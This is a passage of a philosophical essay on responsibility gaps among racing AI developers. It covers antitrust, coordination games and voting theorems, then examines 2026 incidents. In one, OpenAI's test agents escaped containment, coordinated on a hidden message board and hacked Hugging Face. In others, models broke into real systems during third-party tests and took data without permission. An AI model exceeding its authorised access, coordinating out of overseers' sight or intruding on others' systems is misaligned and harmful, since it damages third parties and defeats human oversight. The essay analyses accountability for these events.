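| Pausing agreement | The companies sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails a test. | High, because a court may treat it as an agreement to limit output. |
| Mutual auditor | Each company makes its own contract with the same auditor and pauses when the auditor reports a failure anywhere. | Uncertain. It may work like a joint limit on output, though an independent auditor with objective tests would give the companies an argument for the rule of reason. |
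| Legal requirement | A law or regulation tells the companies to pause. | None, if they are complying with it. |

The law therefore obstructs the agreement that would turn an occasional collection of developers into a group engaged in joint action. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing statutory protections, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, would only partly cover such an arrangement. Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google already face a proposed class action from four subscribers to their chatbots, who claim that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. Shorouk News' *دعوى قضائية* reports that the plaintiffs date the main coordination to 12 September but trace its beginnings to the July statement.

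The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down, but they object that Amodei's proposal "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They have a point, because companies that agree on a common pace can later cite the agreement to defend whatever each of them did. But the plaintiffs may find it difficult to prove an unlawful agreement from an essay and some public replies.

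There is little consensus on whether antitrust law should change. Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competitors discuss joint limits (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies questioned whether this would strengthen the largest developers. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether genuine safety cooperation needs an exemption.

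Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. His remark makes antitrust law a less convincing excuse for doing nothing. The law is a good reason not to sign an agreement to pause, but a much weaker reason to avoid joint safety tests or accident reports, provided the companies keep prices and product plans out of them. Competitors can also generally petition the government together without violating antitrust law. A, B and C would have taken little legal risk by spending a few days on a shared test network.

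### Distrust, China and companies that see no need

Companies also need some assurance that rivals will keep an agreement. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares the problem with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Other countries could detect the banned tests from a distance, but not underground ones. A data centre that is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions, so a limit on self-improvement would be hard to verify without access to the company. Embedded evaluators might provide some of this access, but only at companies that admit them.

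China makes the problem harder. Amodei wants the United States to slow down while keeping its lead through chip export controls, which gives Chinese developers little reason to join. China Daily described the proposal as a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The American and Chinese governments have since agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but American developers have no good evidence that Chinese companies would match a slowdown. That is a reason for American developers to keep any joint delay shorter than their lead, but it doesn't justify refusing to talk among themselves.

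Others reject the diagnosis. Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", which made both an exemption and a law less likely. Meta's chief scientist signed the July statement, but its chief executive was not among the leaders reported to have backed Amodei that day. A company may honestly believe that a slowdown is unnecessary, and it would be unfair to accuse it of ignoring a danger it has examined and found to be small. Held's second case suggests at least that disagreement about the remedy is a reason to form a group to examine the evidence. A company confident of its view should be willing to present it there. It could also share accident reports without conceding anything about how fast development should proceed.

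### Whether anyone must attempt the impossible

If each developer had a duty to help organise the group and did nothing, each is to blame for that omission. A company cannot excuse itself by saying that it could not have organised the others alone, because its duty was only to do its part. A critic could reply that nobody has a duty to attempt coordination that has no prospect of success, so a company that knew its rivals would refuse had no reason to call them.

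The principle is sound, but it protects a company only if its prediction was reasonable. *Being implicated* discusses a case based on Held's in which three passers-by, unaware of one another, hear a man calling from a damaged house. Each walks on because the site is dirty and the weather is bad, not because she has worked out that nobody else will come. Two of them could have saved him, but one alone could not have lifted a beam or fetched help. Still, it seems fair to be indignant with each of them over his death, given what each knew when she ignored him.

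It also matters whether the company would have been pausing alone or proposing a joint pause, because a company can lose a lot by pausing alone but risks little by proposing a joint pause. Suppose that, for each of five developers, a pause by all five is worth 4 and racing while the others pause is worth 3. If at least one other developer races, racing is worth 2 and pausing is worth 0. Let *q* be the chance that all four others pause. Pausing is then the better choice when 4*q* > 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), which means that *q* must exceed two thirds. If the four decide independently and are equally likely to pause, a developer must think each of them is just over 90% likely to do so, because 0.9⁴ is slightly less than two thirds.

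So all five developers could prefer a joint pause and still reasonably decline to go first. But talks and inspections could raise the probability that the others would join, so each developer has a reason to propose them. If a developer never tried to find out what the others would do, its low confidence in them is a poor excuse.

There are cases in which the reply does succeed. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which The New Indian Express summarises, models a race between two players and finds four possible situations:

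- In "Safe Harmony", both players pause.
- In "Trust", both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will exploit it. The example above is of this kind.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses while the player behind sprints to catch up.
- In "Preemption", both race.

If the developers are in the last situation, an invitation to pause together is pointless. In the model, this situation becomes more likely as the winner's advantage grows, so Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" has some importance. A developer that keeps telling governments and investors the same thing helps create the conditions it later cites as an excuse.

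After the events of September, American developers can't say that approaching their American rivals would have been hopeless. Within a day of being asked in public, three of Anthropic's main rivals had expressed support for a slower pace. That support may lead to little, and the incident at Hugging Face had probably made them more willing than they were a year earlier. Even so, a company that had earlier called such an approach hopeless should be able to explain how it knew.

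A developer that seriously tries to organise the others is not to blame if it fails. Whether Anthropic has done enough depends partly on what it did before September and on what it does privately now. It may also be to blame for adding to the pressure to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, though he thinks it lets Anthropic set a better example. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example also leads others to race towards superintelligence, and that its safety standards are still inadequate. Its example could have both effects, so a company could do its part in organising the others and still share the blame for the pressure that made organising necessary.

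The duty to organise therefore narrows the gap in two ways. If the rivals could not reasonably have been expected to organise, they were not an occasional collection, so there was no responsible group, which the gap requires. If they could have been expected to, usually at least one of them neglected its part and is to blame for that. But as with the managers who cut B's tests, it may not be to blame for the deaths themselves.

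Some cases fall between these two. Held's bystanders may all have tried to help, each with a sensible method, and the man died because none of them would accept another's. Developers could fail in the same way if one wants a law first, another wants to begin without waiting for one, and a third prefers voluntary standards. Each could show that it called for coordination and made a reasonable proposal, yet they might have no agreement when the next accident happens.

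## Whether anyone is left to blame

When several developers make reasonable proposals but still fail to agree, there may be nobody to blame for the next accident. Showing this would require checking everyone who contributed and finding that each fails to meet at least one condition for blame. Philosophers dispute whether such cases ever occur. Much of the dispute concerns committees, where it is easy to see what each person did.

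### A decision that every member opposed

When B's three managers voted on the sale of an agent, one of them was in favour, so a critic could at least have blamed that manager. Philip Pettit describes a case with no such person. As Braham and van Hees retell it, three workers must decide whether to give up some pay to buy a safety device. They will buy it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable, and they decide each question by majority vote.

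| | Is the danger serious? | Does the device work? | Is the loss bearable? | Should they give up the pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First worker | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second worker | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third worker | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the rule |

All three workers lose pay, although all three think they shouldn't. If the families of the poorer workers complain, each worker can reply that he was against it and could not have foreseen what the procedure would do. Pettit concludes that the families can blame only the group. He calls this the "problem of no hands", and it worries him because people could arrange their decisions so that none of them ever has to take the blame.

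Braham and van Hees think Pettit was too quick to find what they call a responsibility void, an outcome for which no individual involved is responsible. Each worker helped cause the decision, and any of them could have stopped it by changing one "yes" to "no". They did not know this when they voted, but any of them could have made sure not to be a cause by answering "no" to all three questions. Under the avoidance condition, all three are therefore responsible if voting against one's real opinion was a reasonable alternative. If it wasn't, Pettit is right. Braham and van Hees say that Pettit never settles whether it was reasonable, and that the answer varies. Voting tactically seems acceptable when people disagree about interests or values, but less so when a committee consists of experts consulted for their honest opinions.

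A release committee at a frontier developer is of the second kind. The committee would be useless if its members lied about whether the tests were adequate, but they also have honest options. A manager who sees that the separate votes are about to approve a sale nobody wants can say so and ask for a direct vote on it. An inquiry can also look at choices made before the vote, since Braham and van Hees point out that a member who voted against a decision may still be responsible for it through agreeing to join the committee. The workers might reasonably be surprised once by the result of their procedure, but they would have less excuse if they kept the procedure and got the same result again.

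Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, accept that Pettit's procedure leaves no voids if people may vote untruthfully, but they prove that some other procedures do leave them. A procedure avoids voids if each criterion always counts in the same direction, as in Pettit's case, where a "yes" can only help the device. Voids can arise when a "yes" on the same criterion sometimes helps and sometimes hurts.

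For example, suppose the hospital group has to put exactly one of the three agents in charge of network security. If none is in charge, intruders can get in, and if two agents are in charge, they interfere with each other. Three network managers vote on each agent separately. One votes only for A's agent, another only for B's and the last only for C's. Each agent gets one vote out of three, so none is put in charge, and an intruder shuts down the wards.

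None of the managers could have voted better. If each thought the other two were equally likely to vote "yes" or "no" on any agent, naming exactly one agent gave a 52% chance of a safe result. Naming none gave 42%, and naming two or three gave even less. Lying would therefore not have helped, and nobody is to blame unless somebody should have noticed the flaw in the procedure. The obvious remedy is for the managers to talk before they vote.

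### Harm that exceeds the blame

Thompson argued in 2014 that individuals bear some responsibility for an oil spill or a financial crisis, but not enough to account for all of it. Even after an inquiry has blamed and punished everyone as far as it fairly can, on this view, the enormity of the disaster still exceeds the sum of what the individuals did.

This is plausible but different from Pettit's claim. His workers bear no responsibility, whereas the people Thompson has in mind may each bear some. Whether there is also a responsibility gap depends on what those people are responsible for. There is no gap if B's managers are to blame for the patients' deaths, however modest their fault, but the gap remains if they are to blame only for cutting the tests.

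It is also unclear how to add up blame and compare it with a number of deaths. Parfit denied that wrongdoers divide a fixed quantity of blame, and the philosopher Michael Zimmerman rejects the idea that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people take part. If five people can each be fully responsible for the same death, more hands could produce more total blame than the harm seems to warrant. Thompson's claim makes better sense as a comparison between the harm and people's *faults*. A small fault can lead to a terrible result, as when a driver glances at a phone and kills a cyclist.

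That can also happen when one person acts alone, so the excess isn't peculiar to the problem of many hands. But it is probably more common when many people contribute, because a disaster may happen only if several small faults coincide. Cutting eight weeks of tests might have done no harm if C had kept its approval step. It would be unfair to make up the difference by blaming B's managers for more than they did. Thompson doesn't suggest this, and turns instead to who should oversee the design of organisations in future.

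### An abundance of people who owe an answer

According to Kiener's *AI and Responsibility*, the trouble with AI is that too many people are responsible for the harm it causes. He means a kind of responsibility he calls strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm if they helped cause it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. They then owe the victims an explanation and a justification of their conduct, even if they did nothing wrong.

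Kiener's main example comes from Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every precaution runs over a child through bad luck. He would disrespect the parents if he told them that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener explains this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when someone fails to act on a reason, it remains as a reason to do the next best thing. The driver had a reason to keep pedestrians safe. He can no longer keep this child safe, so he should at least answer to the parents, even if he can only tell them that he did his best.

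The same reasoning makes many people answerable when an AI system causes harm. In one of Kiener's cases, Carol designed a self-driving car to speed up when the road looks clear, but the car sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly on wet surfaces. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither choice would have caused the crash without the other, yet both Carol and Dan are answerable for all of it. So are the testers, interface designers and safety consultants who contributed. A smaller contribution may weaken a person's duty to answer, but does not remove it. A person whose action caused nothing owes no answer, even if that action would have caused the crash had Dan's not done so.

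Kiener writes about AI harms in general, and his cases involve accidents with a single system, so applying his view to a race between companies extends it. His view applies easily to what each company's own agent did at the hospital, since each company had an obligation to guard against errors on a hospital network. It is harder to apply to the pressure that A put on B by selling first. Kiener ties these obligations to the risks normally associated with an activity. Product launches do normally make rivals hurry, but few people think a seller has to guard against this. Frontier developers may be an exception, because many of their own staff have said publicly that the pressure is dangerous. If A had no such obligation, it would be answerable for its agent's settings but not for B's shortened tests.

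One objection is that a gap in blame remains. Kiener replies that a gap exists only if responsibility is both missing and needed. He says it is unclear what blame would add if people reliably answered to those they had harmed, though an inquiry that uncovers a fault may still lead to blame. His reply seems too optimistic about competing companies. A sincere explanation from B's managers would matter to the patients' families, but the managers might give one after every accident and go on cutting tests. Blame and its penalties give them a reason to stop. Kiener shows that victims have somebody to question even when nobody is at fault, but he doesn't show that somebody is always to blame.

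He adds that, in practice, nobody has the means to question everyone who contributed, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. One solution is for somebody to volunteer, so that the others can hold that person answerable without injustice. Thompson's warning about leaders who accept full responsibility applies here, so a volunteer should open the inquiry and not replace it. There can still be an accountability gap when many people are answerable, because they may owe explanations that no institution ever makes them give.

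### Why ruling out voids means allowing fragmentation

Braham and van Hees prove that, unless one person has all the power, no procedure that companies or regulators design can ensure both that somebody is always responsible and that everyone responsible has the same share in every part of the result.

Their model has a set of people *N*, a set *X* of at least three possible outcomes, and a rule π that turns everybody's choices into one outcome. A feature *F* of an outcome is a set of outcomes that have something in common, such as all those in which a company sells its agent this year. A person *i* who chooses *s* is responsible for *F* if two things are true:

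1. The choice *s* was a cause of *F* under the NESS test.
2. Another choice *s*′ had a higher avoidance potential, so that ρᵢ(*F* | *s*′) > ρᵢ(*F* | *s*).

Here ρᵢ is the probability, given what *i* believes about the others, that *i* will not be a cause of *F*. The theorem concerns three properties:

- **No dictator.** Nobody can secure every possible outcome alone. A dictator would be a person *i* who, for each *x* in *X*, has a choice *s* with π(*s*) = *x* whatever the others do.
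- **No voids.** However people choose, at least one of them is responsible for each feature of the result.
- **No fragmentation.** However people choose, everyone who is responsible for anything is responsible for the same features.

The theorem says that a procedure with no voids and no fragmentation has a dictator:

no voids + no fragmentation ⇒ dictator

It follows that a procedure without a dictator can exclude voids only by allowing fragmentation.

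To see why, suppose that some executives are choosing between selling an agent now, selling it later and cancelling it, under a procedure with no voids and no fragmentation. Every feature of the result must then have somebody responsible for it, and anyone responsible for one feature must be responsible for all of them. Now consider an executive who does all she can to have the agent cancelled, which makes her as unlikely as possible to be a cause of its *not* being cancelled. If the company sells it anyway, she isn't responsible for its not being cancelled, so she isn't responsible for any other feature of the result either. All the responsibility falls on people who did not push for cancellation. If nobody had pushed for the result, everyone would escape responsibility in this way and there would be a void.

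One person must then have the power to secure every outcome. Braham and van Hees first show that if a group gets its way while everyone else pushes for something different, it can always get its way. Suppose the smallest group that can always have the agent cancelled has several members. One of them switches to selling later, the rest still push to cancel, and everyone outside the group pushes to sell now. The company can't sell now, because the outsiders could then always get their way, which contradicts the group's power to cancel. It can't cancel either, because a smaller group would then have that power. So the company sells later, and one executive gets their way against everyone else. A further step shows that this executive could also have had the agent cancelled without help, so the smallest group has only one member. The same argument works for each outcome, and two people can't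 each have the power to secure a different one, so the same person can secure them all.

The proof assumes that people choose freely, understand the situation and have only reasonable alternatives. It also assumes that any set of outcomes can count as a morally relevant feature, though it doesn't use every such set, and that the choice most likely to make someone a cause of a feature is also the one least likely to make them a cause of its absence. The proof shows only that at least one combination of choices produces a void or fragmentation. In one of Braham and van Hees's examples, three people vote for *x*, *y* or *z*. *x* wins if anyone votes for it, *y* wins if anyone votes for it and nobody votes for *x*, and *z* wins only if all three vote for it. If each is sure that the others will vote for *z*, and all do, they are responsible for the same features. If one of them votes for *x*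 instead, he is responsible for every feature of the result, and the other two are responsible only for the rejection of *y*.

Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to voids or a dictator. A void could let culpable managers escape blame after a disaster such as the gas leak at Bhopal, and it gives nobody a reason to prevent the next one. But fragmentation also has drawbacks. People can argue about whose part was worse, and those with equal power can end up with unequal responsibility. People can also be responsible for outcomes that conflict with their values. In the 2000 American presidential election, Ralph Nader's voters in Florida were partly responsible for George W. Bush's victory because they could have voted for Al Gore, though most of them strongly opposed Bush.

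No frontier developer can dictate what the whole industry does. Any arrangement among rival developers that always leaves somebody responsible will therefore sometimes make them responsible for different things, as when A is responsible for selling early, B for running short tests and C for its missing approval step. An inquiry that ends with a list of separate faults like these has not failed.

Allowing fragmentation still leaves some voids. Braham and van Hees describe two friends who arrange to meet but forget to say where. They might meet at Grand Central Station or at Café Central, and each thinks the other equally likely to go to either. One goes to the station and the other to the café. Both are responsible for where they went, but neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because going to the other place would have been no more likely to prevent it. This example is harmless,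 but Braham and van Hees cite a case from India in which a coordination problem among sharecroppers helps keep people poor.

### Two developers who race or slow down

The theorem assumes that every alternative is reasonable, which competing developers deny. In a simple game, developers A and B each choose whether to race or slow down, and a catastrophe follows if at least one races. A developer that races is a cause of the catastrophe whatever the other does, and a developer that slows down never is. Slowing down therefore always has the higher avoidance potential, and the only remaining question is whether it is reasonable.

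| A's choice | B's choice | Catastrophe? | Responsible if slowing is always reasonable | Responsible if slowing is reasonable only when the other slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Race | Yes | A and B | Nobody |
| Race | Slow | Yes | A | A |
| Slow | Race | Yes | B | B |
| Slow | Slow | No | – | – |

If slowing is always reasonable, there is no void, because a catastrophe happens only if at least one developer races, and every developer that races is responsible for it. The same was true of the herders on the common pasture. Responsibility for the catastrophe is also not fragmented, even though there is no dictator. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only when there are at least three outcomes, because this game has two. If a catastrophe caused by A's system and one caused by B's system count as different outcomes, there are three, and the theorem applies.

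The last column is more troubling. For Braham and van Hees, what is reasonable for a developer depends on what the others do, so their view is consistent with saying that a developer need not slow down while its rival races. If both race, each has an excuse only because the other is racing. This is a responsibility void, and it is also a responsibility gap if others can reasonably hold the two developers responsible together, for instance because they should have organised.

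Institutions partly decide which column describes the developers' situation. Suppose slowing down costs a developer 2 units of profit if its rival races. A fine of 1.5 units for racing reduces that cost to 0.5. Racing is still slightly more profitable, so the fine may not change what a selfish company does. But it changes what others can reasonably demand, because a company that won't give up 0.5 units to avoid causing a catastrophe has a very poor excuse. Rules can therefore close a void even while racing remains more profitable. A developer cannot open a void in the same way through its own policy. It may adopt a competitor clause, under which it need not slow down unless its rivals do, but the clause doesn't make slowing down any less reasonable.

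Developers also help shape the institutions they operate under. If a law could have bound both A and B, and A lobbied against it without good reason, A helped create the conditions in which slowing down was too much to ask. If the game is taken to start a step earlier, with the choice between supporting and opposing the law, A may be responsible for the catastrophe because of that choice, even if its later decision to race was excusable. The responsibility void remains only if the earlier choices were also excusable, or if nobody could have known where they would lead.

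### When slowing down might increase the risk

The game leaves out the developers' best argument, which is that a developer that slows down alone could make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose that if two developers race, each has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If only one slows down, its chance falls to 2%, but its rival rushes to win its customers and the rival's chance rises to 20%. These figures are invented, and chosen so that the argument holds.

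| Total risk | B races | B slows |
|---|---|---|
| A races | 19.0% | 21.6% |
| A slows | 21.6% | 4.0% |

If A alone slows down, the total risk rises from 19.0% to 21.6%, but the chance that A's own system causes the catastrophe falls from 10% to 2%. The avoidance condition concerns a person's chance of being a cause, not the chance of the harm. A simple reading of it can't be right, because it implies that A is to blame for not slowing down, even though slowing down raises the total risk.

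There are two ways to avoid this result. The simpler is to call an option unreasonable if it makes the catastrophe more likely. The other is to count A as a cause of what B does in response. Ten of B's twenty points exist only because A slowed down, so A's chance of being a cause is 1 − 0.98 × 0.9, or 11.8%, which is higher than the 10% chance it has if it races. Anyone who blames A for hurrying B by selling early should accept this calculation, since it treats the effects of A's restraint the same way as the effects of its haste. On either approach, A is not responsible if it races because B is certain to race. The same is true of B, so if both race and a catastrophe follows, there is a responsibility void.

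This can happen even when neither developer is more careless than the other. The two are identical, and both are right that slowing down alone is dangerous. Their position is much like that of the friends who failed to meet, because what each should do depends on what the other does. This is probably the most convincing case of a real gap between rival developers, since slowing down together would have cut the risk from 19% to 4%.

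But the excuse works only if each developer is nearly certain that the other will race. If B might slow down too, A has to weigh a chance of lowering the total risk by 17.6 points against a chance of raising it by 2.6. Slowing down lowers the expected risk unless A is at least about 87% sure that B will race, and A would need good grounds for being that sure. The excuse fails altogether if B reacts less strongly. If B's risk rose only to 15%, the total would be 16.7%, and slowing down would reduce the risk even if B was certain to race.

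### Voids among developers who cooperate

Whether a void is possible also depends on how the developers think about the choice. A competitor asks "What should I do?", while a cooperator asks "What should we do?" and then does their part in the best joint plan. There is an argument that voids arise only among cooperators, although one might expect them mainly among competitors.

Suppose first that the developers compete. If they are justified in competing, they don't form a group that others can hold responsible, so there is no collective responsibility for individuals to fall short of. If they ought to have been cooperating, each one that competed is to blame for competing. On this argument, competition can produce a tragedy but not a responsibility gap. That is correct if a gap requires a responsible group. But when competing was justified, the victims still have nobody to blame, which Braham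 and van Hees would call a void.

Among developers that do cooperate, a responsibility gap can arise in two ways. The first is that they disagree about the facts. Suppose A and B have agreed to pause whenever a model shows a dangerous ability. Both examine the same test results, and B pauses while A concludes that the model is harmless. If A is wrong and people die, A is to blame unless its belief was justified. If the best tests available did support A's conclusion, there may be nobody to blame. A developer that has publicly doubted its own tests will find it harder to show that its confidence was justified.

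They may instead agree about the facts but have several equally good plans and no way to choose between them. Suppose A and B both want somebody to test their agents together, and either could do it. Each expects the other to run the test and doesn't want to duplicate the work, so the agents go into hospitals without being tested together. Each can ask why the other didn't run the test, and if they had no chance to talk, neither complaint is stronger.

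An advance agreement would close this gap, because whoever broke it would be at fault. An established custom could do the same. If everyone knew that the company whose agent arrives last on a network runs the joint test, a company that ignored the custom could not say it expected another company to run the test. Frontier developers can talk to one another and have had time to settle such questions, so they can seldom claim they had no way to choose who would act. After one such accident, they would also know their plan was incomplete, and leaving it incomplete would be a fault in itself.

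## Who answered for the AI agent incidents of 2026

Frontier developers had several accidents in 2026 in which AI agents they were testing broke into other organisations' computers. The damage was small compared with the hospital deaths, but the companies kept records and published accounts of what went wrong, so one can ask whether the people responsible were hard to find or simply had nobody to answer to.

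### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sold to customers, and a research model it never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them, and it relied on an isolated test environment to contain the agents. The environment failed to contain them, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

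*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although each should have been working alone. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Several outsiders contributed. JFrog, a software company, had made a program with undiscovered flaws. Hugging Face's systems also had flaws, and some of its users had left their login details where anyone could find them. ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was using, included by mistake some tasks that may be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198.

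All of these may count as causes under the NESS test, but most of the outsiders have good excuses. JFrog, for example, could hardly have fixed flaws it didn't know about. But OpenAI had several warnings, and it could also have noticed that its models never solved a fifth of the test.

### What people at OpenAI knew

The agents' first known message on the board dates from 12 May, two months before the attack. People at OpenAI then had at least three chances to recognise the danger:

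- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run. They saw that the agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed a server, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They shut the server down and later rebuilt it. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or what it meant, and the tests restarted on 7 July.

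The agents were back on the internet the next day.

Thompson's remark about badly designed organisations fits this sequence fairly well. In May, the team that knew about the problem may not have had the power to stop the tests, and the leaders who had that power in July didn't know enough. The responders of 27 June are harder to excuse, because they knew about the message board and gave the advice themselves. Whether they deserve blame depends on what their instructions said and whether anyone had told them what happened in May. OpenAI now promises to clarify who decides whether to pause or end a test after such an incident, which suggests that this was unclear before. If the responders followed vague rules as well as they could, the fault lies mainly with whoever left them vague.

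The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI launched on or after 7 July, so stopping the June run would not have been enough by itself to prevent the attack. It would not have happened without the restart, and waiting a few weeks for a fuller investigation seems like a reasonable alternative. Whoever approved the restart is therefore a good candidate for individual responsibility, but is not named in OpenAI's report.

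Someone also decided which tests to monitor. OpenAI already used software to check the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not use the software on these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may slightly overstate how much warning the team would have had at the time, because OpenAI has improved the software since July and made the estimate knowing what to look for. Even so, using an existing safeguard on a test of dangerous abilities was a modest thing to expect.

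This looks more like fragmented responsibility than a responsibility void. One group may be at fault for a warning that was passed on too slowly, another for advising that the run continue, and a third for restarting the tests.

### An answer from the company

OpenAI acted fairly quickly once it understood what had happened. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether OpenAI's own data was safe. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably the attackers and told Hugging Face. It disclosed this publicly a day later (OpenAI, 2026). It shut down the research model and afterwards paused some of its training.

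OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the incident "should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in its response to early warnings had contributed. This is a real admission, but the post refers to the people involved only as "an internal team", "on-call response staff" and "leaders", and lists only OpenAI as its author. It also describes "dangerous actions that no human directed", which is true of the attack, but a human decided to restart the tests.

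Leaving out names can be reasonable. Engineers often hold "blameless" reviews, which look for causes without accusing anyone, because staff who fear punishment hide their mistakes. If OpenAI had dismissed the on-call responder, the next team to notice something odd might have kept quiet. A blameless review helps a company learn from an accident, but it can't establish that nobody was to blame. Leaving out names is also harder to justify for executives than for a junior employee answering alerts, because executives decide how much risk the company takes.

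METR's study did not fill this gap. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and read or analysed more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also pointed out. The study did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove anything that wasn't already public, though METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

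METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, and there is no good reason to doubt them. But they concern why the agents behaved as they did, and nobody independent investigated why the staff acted as they did. METR was also not a forum in Bovens's sense, because it could not penalize OpenAI or compel it to explain itself.

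METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the version of METR's study posted to the forum LessWrong, wanted the law to require outside investigations after serious incidents and to give investigators the kind of access that American air crash investigators have.

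Hugging Face could have pressed for more, but its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. Hugging Face can forgive an intrusion into its own systems but not on behalf of others, and the agents also used accounts on four other services during the incident.

### One contractor and several developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest was in April. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

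These tests took place in an environment built by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for frontier developers. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Claude did have access, and neither company noticed. Anthropic concedes that each could have checked the connection beforehand or read the records more carefully afterwards. The companies resemble the two developers who each expect the other to run a joint test, but checking would have taken very little effort here, so relying on the other company is a poor excuse for either.

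Anthropic says that many factors contributed but that it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In van de Poel's terms, it accepts an obligation to fix the problem and gives an account of what happened, but the words "as if" leave open how much blame it deserves. That is better than blaming the contractor, though the victims may care how much Anthropic was at fault.

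Like Anthropic's models, models from Meta and OpenAI compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, and these companies also blamed a "misconfiguration", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). This OpenAI incident was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* noted that Irregular's website also lists Google as a customer. A fault at one supplier can therefore affect several rivals at once, and this supplier's job was to help make their models safe.

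Irregular's brief post, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, traces all the disclosures to one underlying issue in a single evaluation scenario, which Irregular says it resolved before Anthropic disclosed its incidents. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, unless the two companies use the word differently. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, found that the post added nothing to earlier disclosures and gave no total number of incidents. Irregular had earlier told The Record that there were "no current open issues", but declined to say whether "issues" meant configuration errors or undisclosed break-ins.

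Irregular also explained that it had waited for its customers to comment first, out of respect for their own processes. That is normal for a contractor, but it shows that Irregular answers to its customers, and the organisations that Claude broke into were not among them. Two of those organisations had not noticed the intrusion until Anthropic told them in late July, so they could not have demanded an explanation from anyone before then. They might never have found out if OpenAI had kept quiet.

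Later disclosures involved public bodies. TecnoAndroid's *FTC indaga su OpenAI e Anthropic* reports that an OpenAI model took passwords from a government site and downloaded 24 years of hospital data without mentioning that it had no permission. OpenAI's models also interacted improperly with Australian and American government sites. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned to try things out on randomly chosen web pages, told the Philadelphia police that it might have information about an unsolved murder and sent 20 visa applications to the State Department. The police site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic informed the White House and the affected agencies.

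The table lists the contributors to the main cases. Where a company has not said who made a decision, the table describes the person by the decision they made.

| Contributor | Causal role | Knowledge | Alternative | Who answered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team, late May | Its observations did not lead to an effective response | Saw the message board and internet access | Press for a wider response, if it didn't | OpenAI as a company | New rules on escalating concerns |
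| OpenAI on-call staff, 27 June | Advised letting the run continue | Knew that agents were using a message board | Advise stopping it | OpenAI as a company | Clearer rules on who can stop a run |
| Whoever restarted OpenAI's tests, 7 July | Made the attack possible | Probably knew that agents had taken over a server | Investigate for longer | OpenAI as a company | Shutdown of the model, pauses in training |
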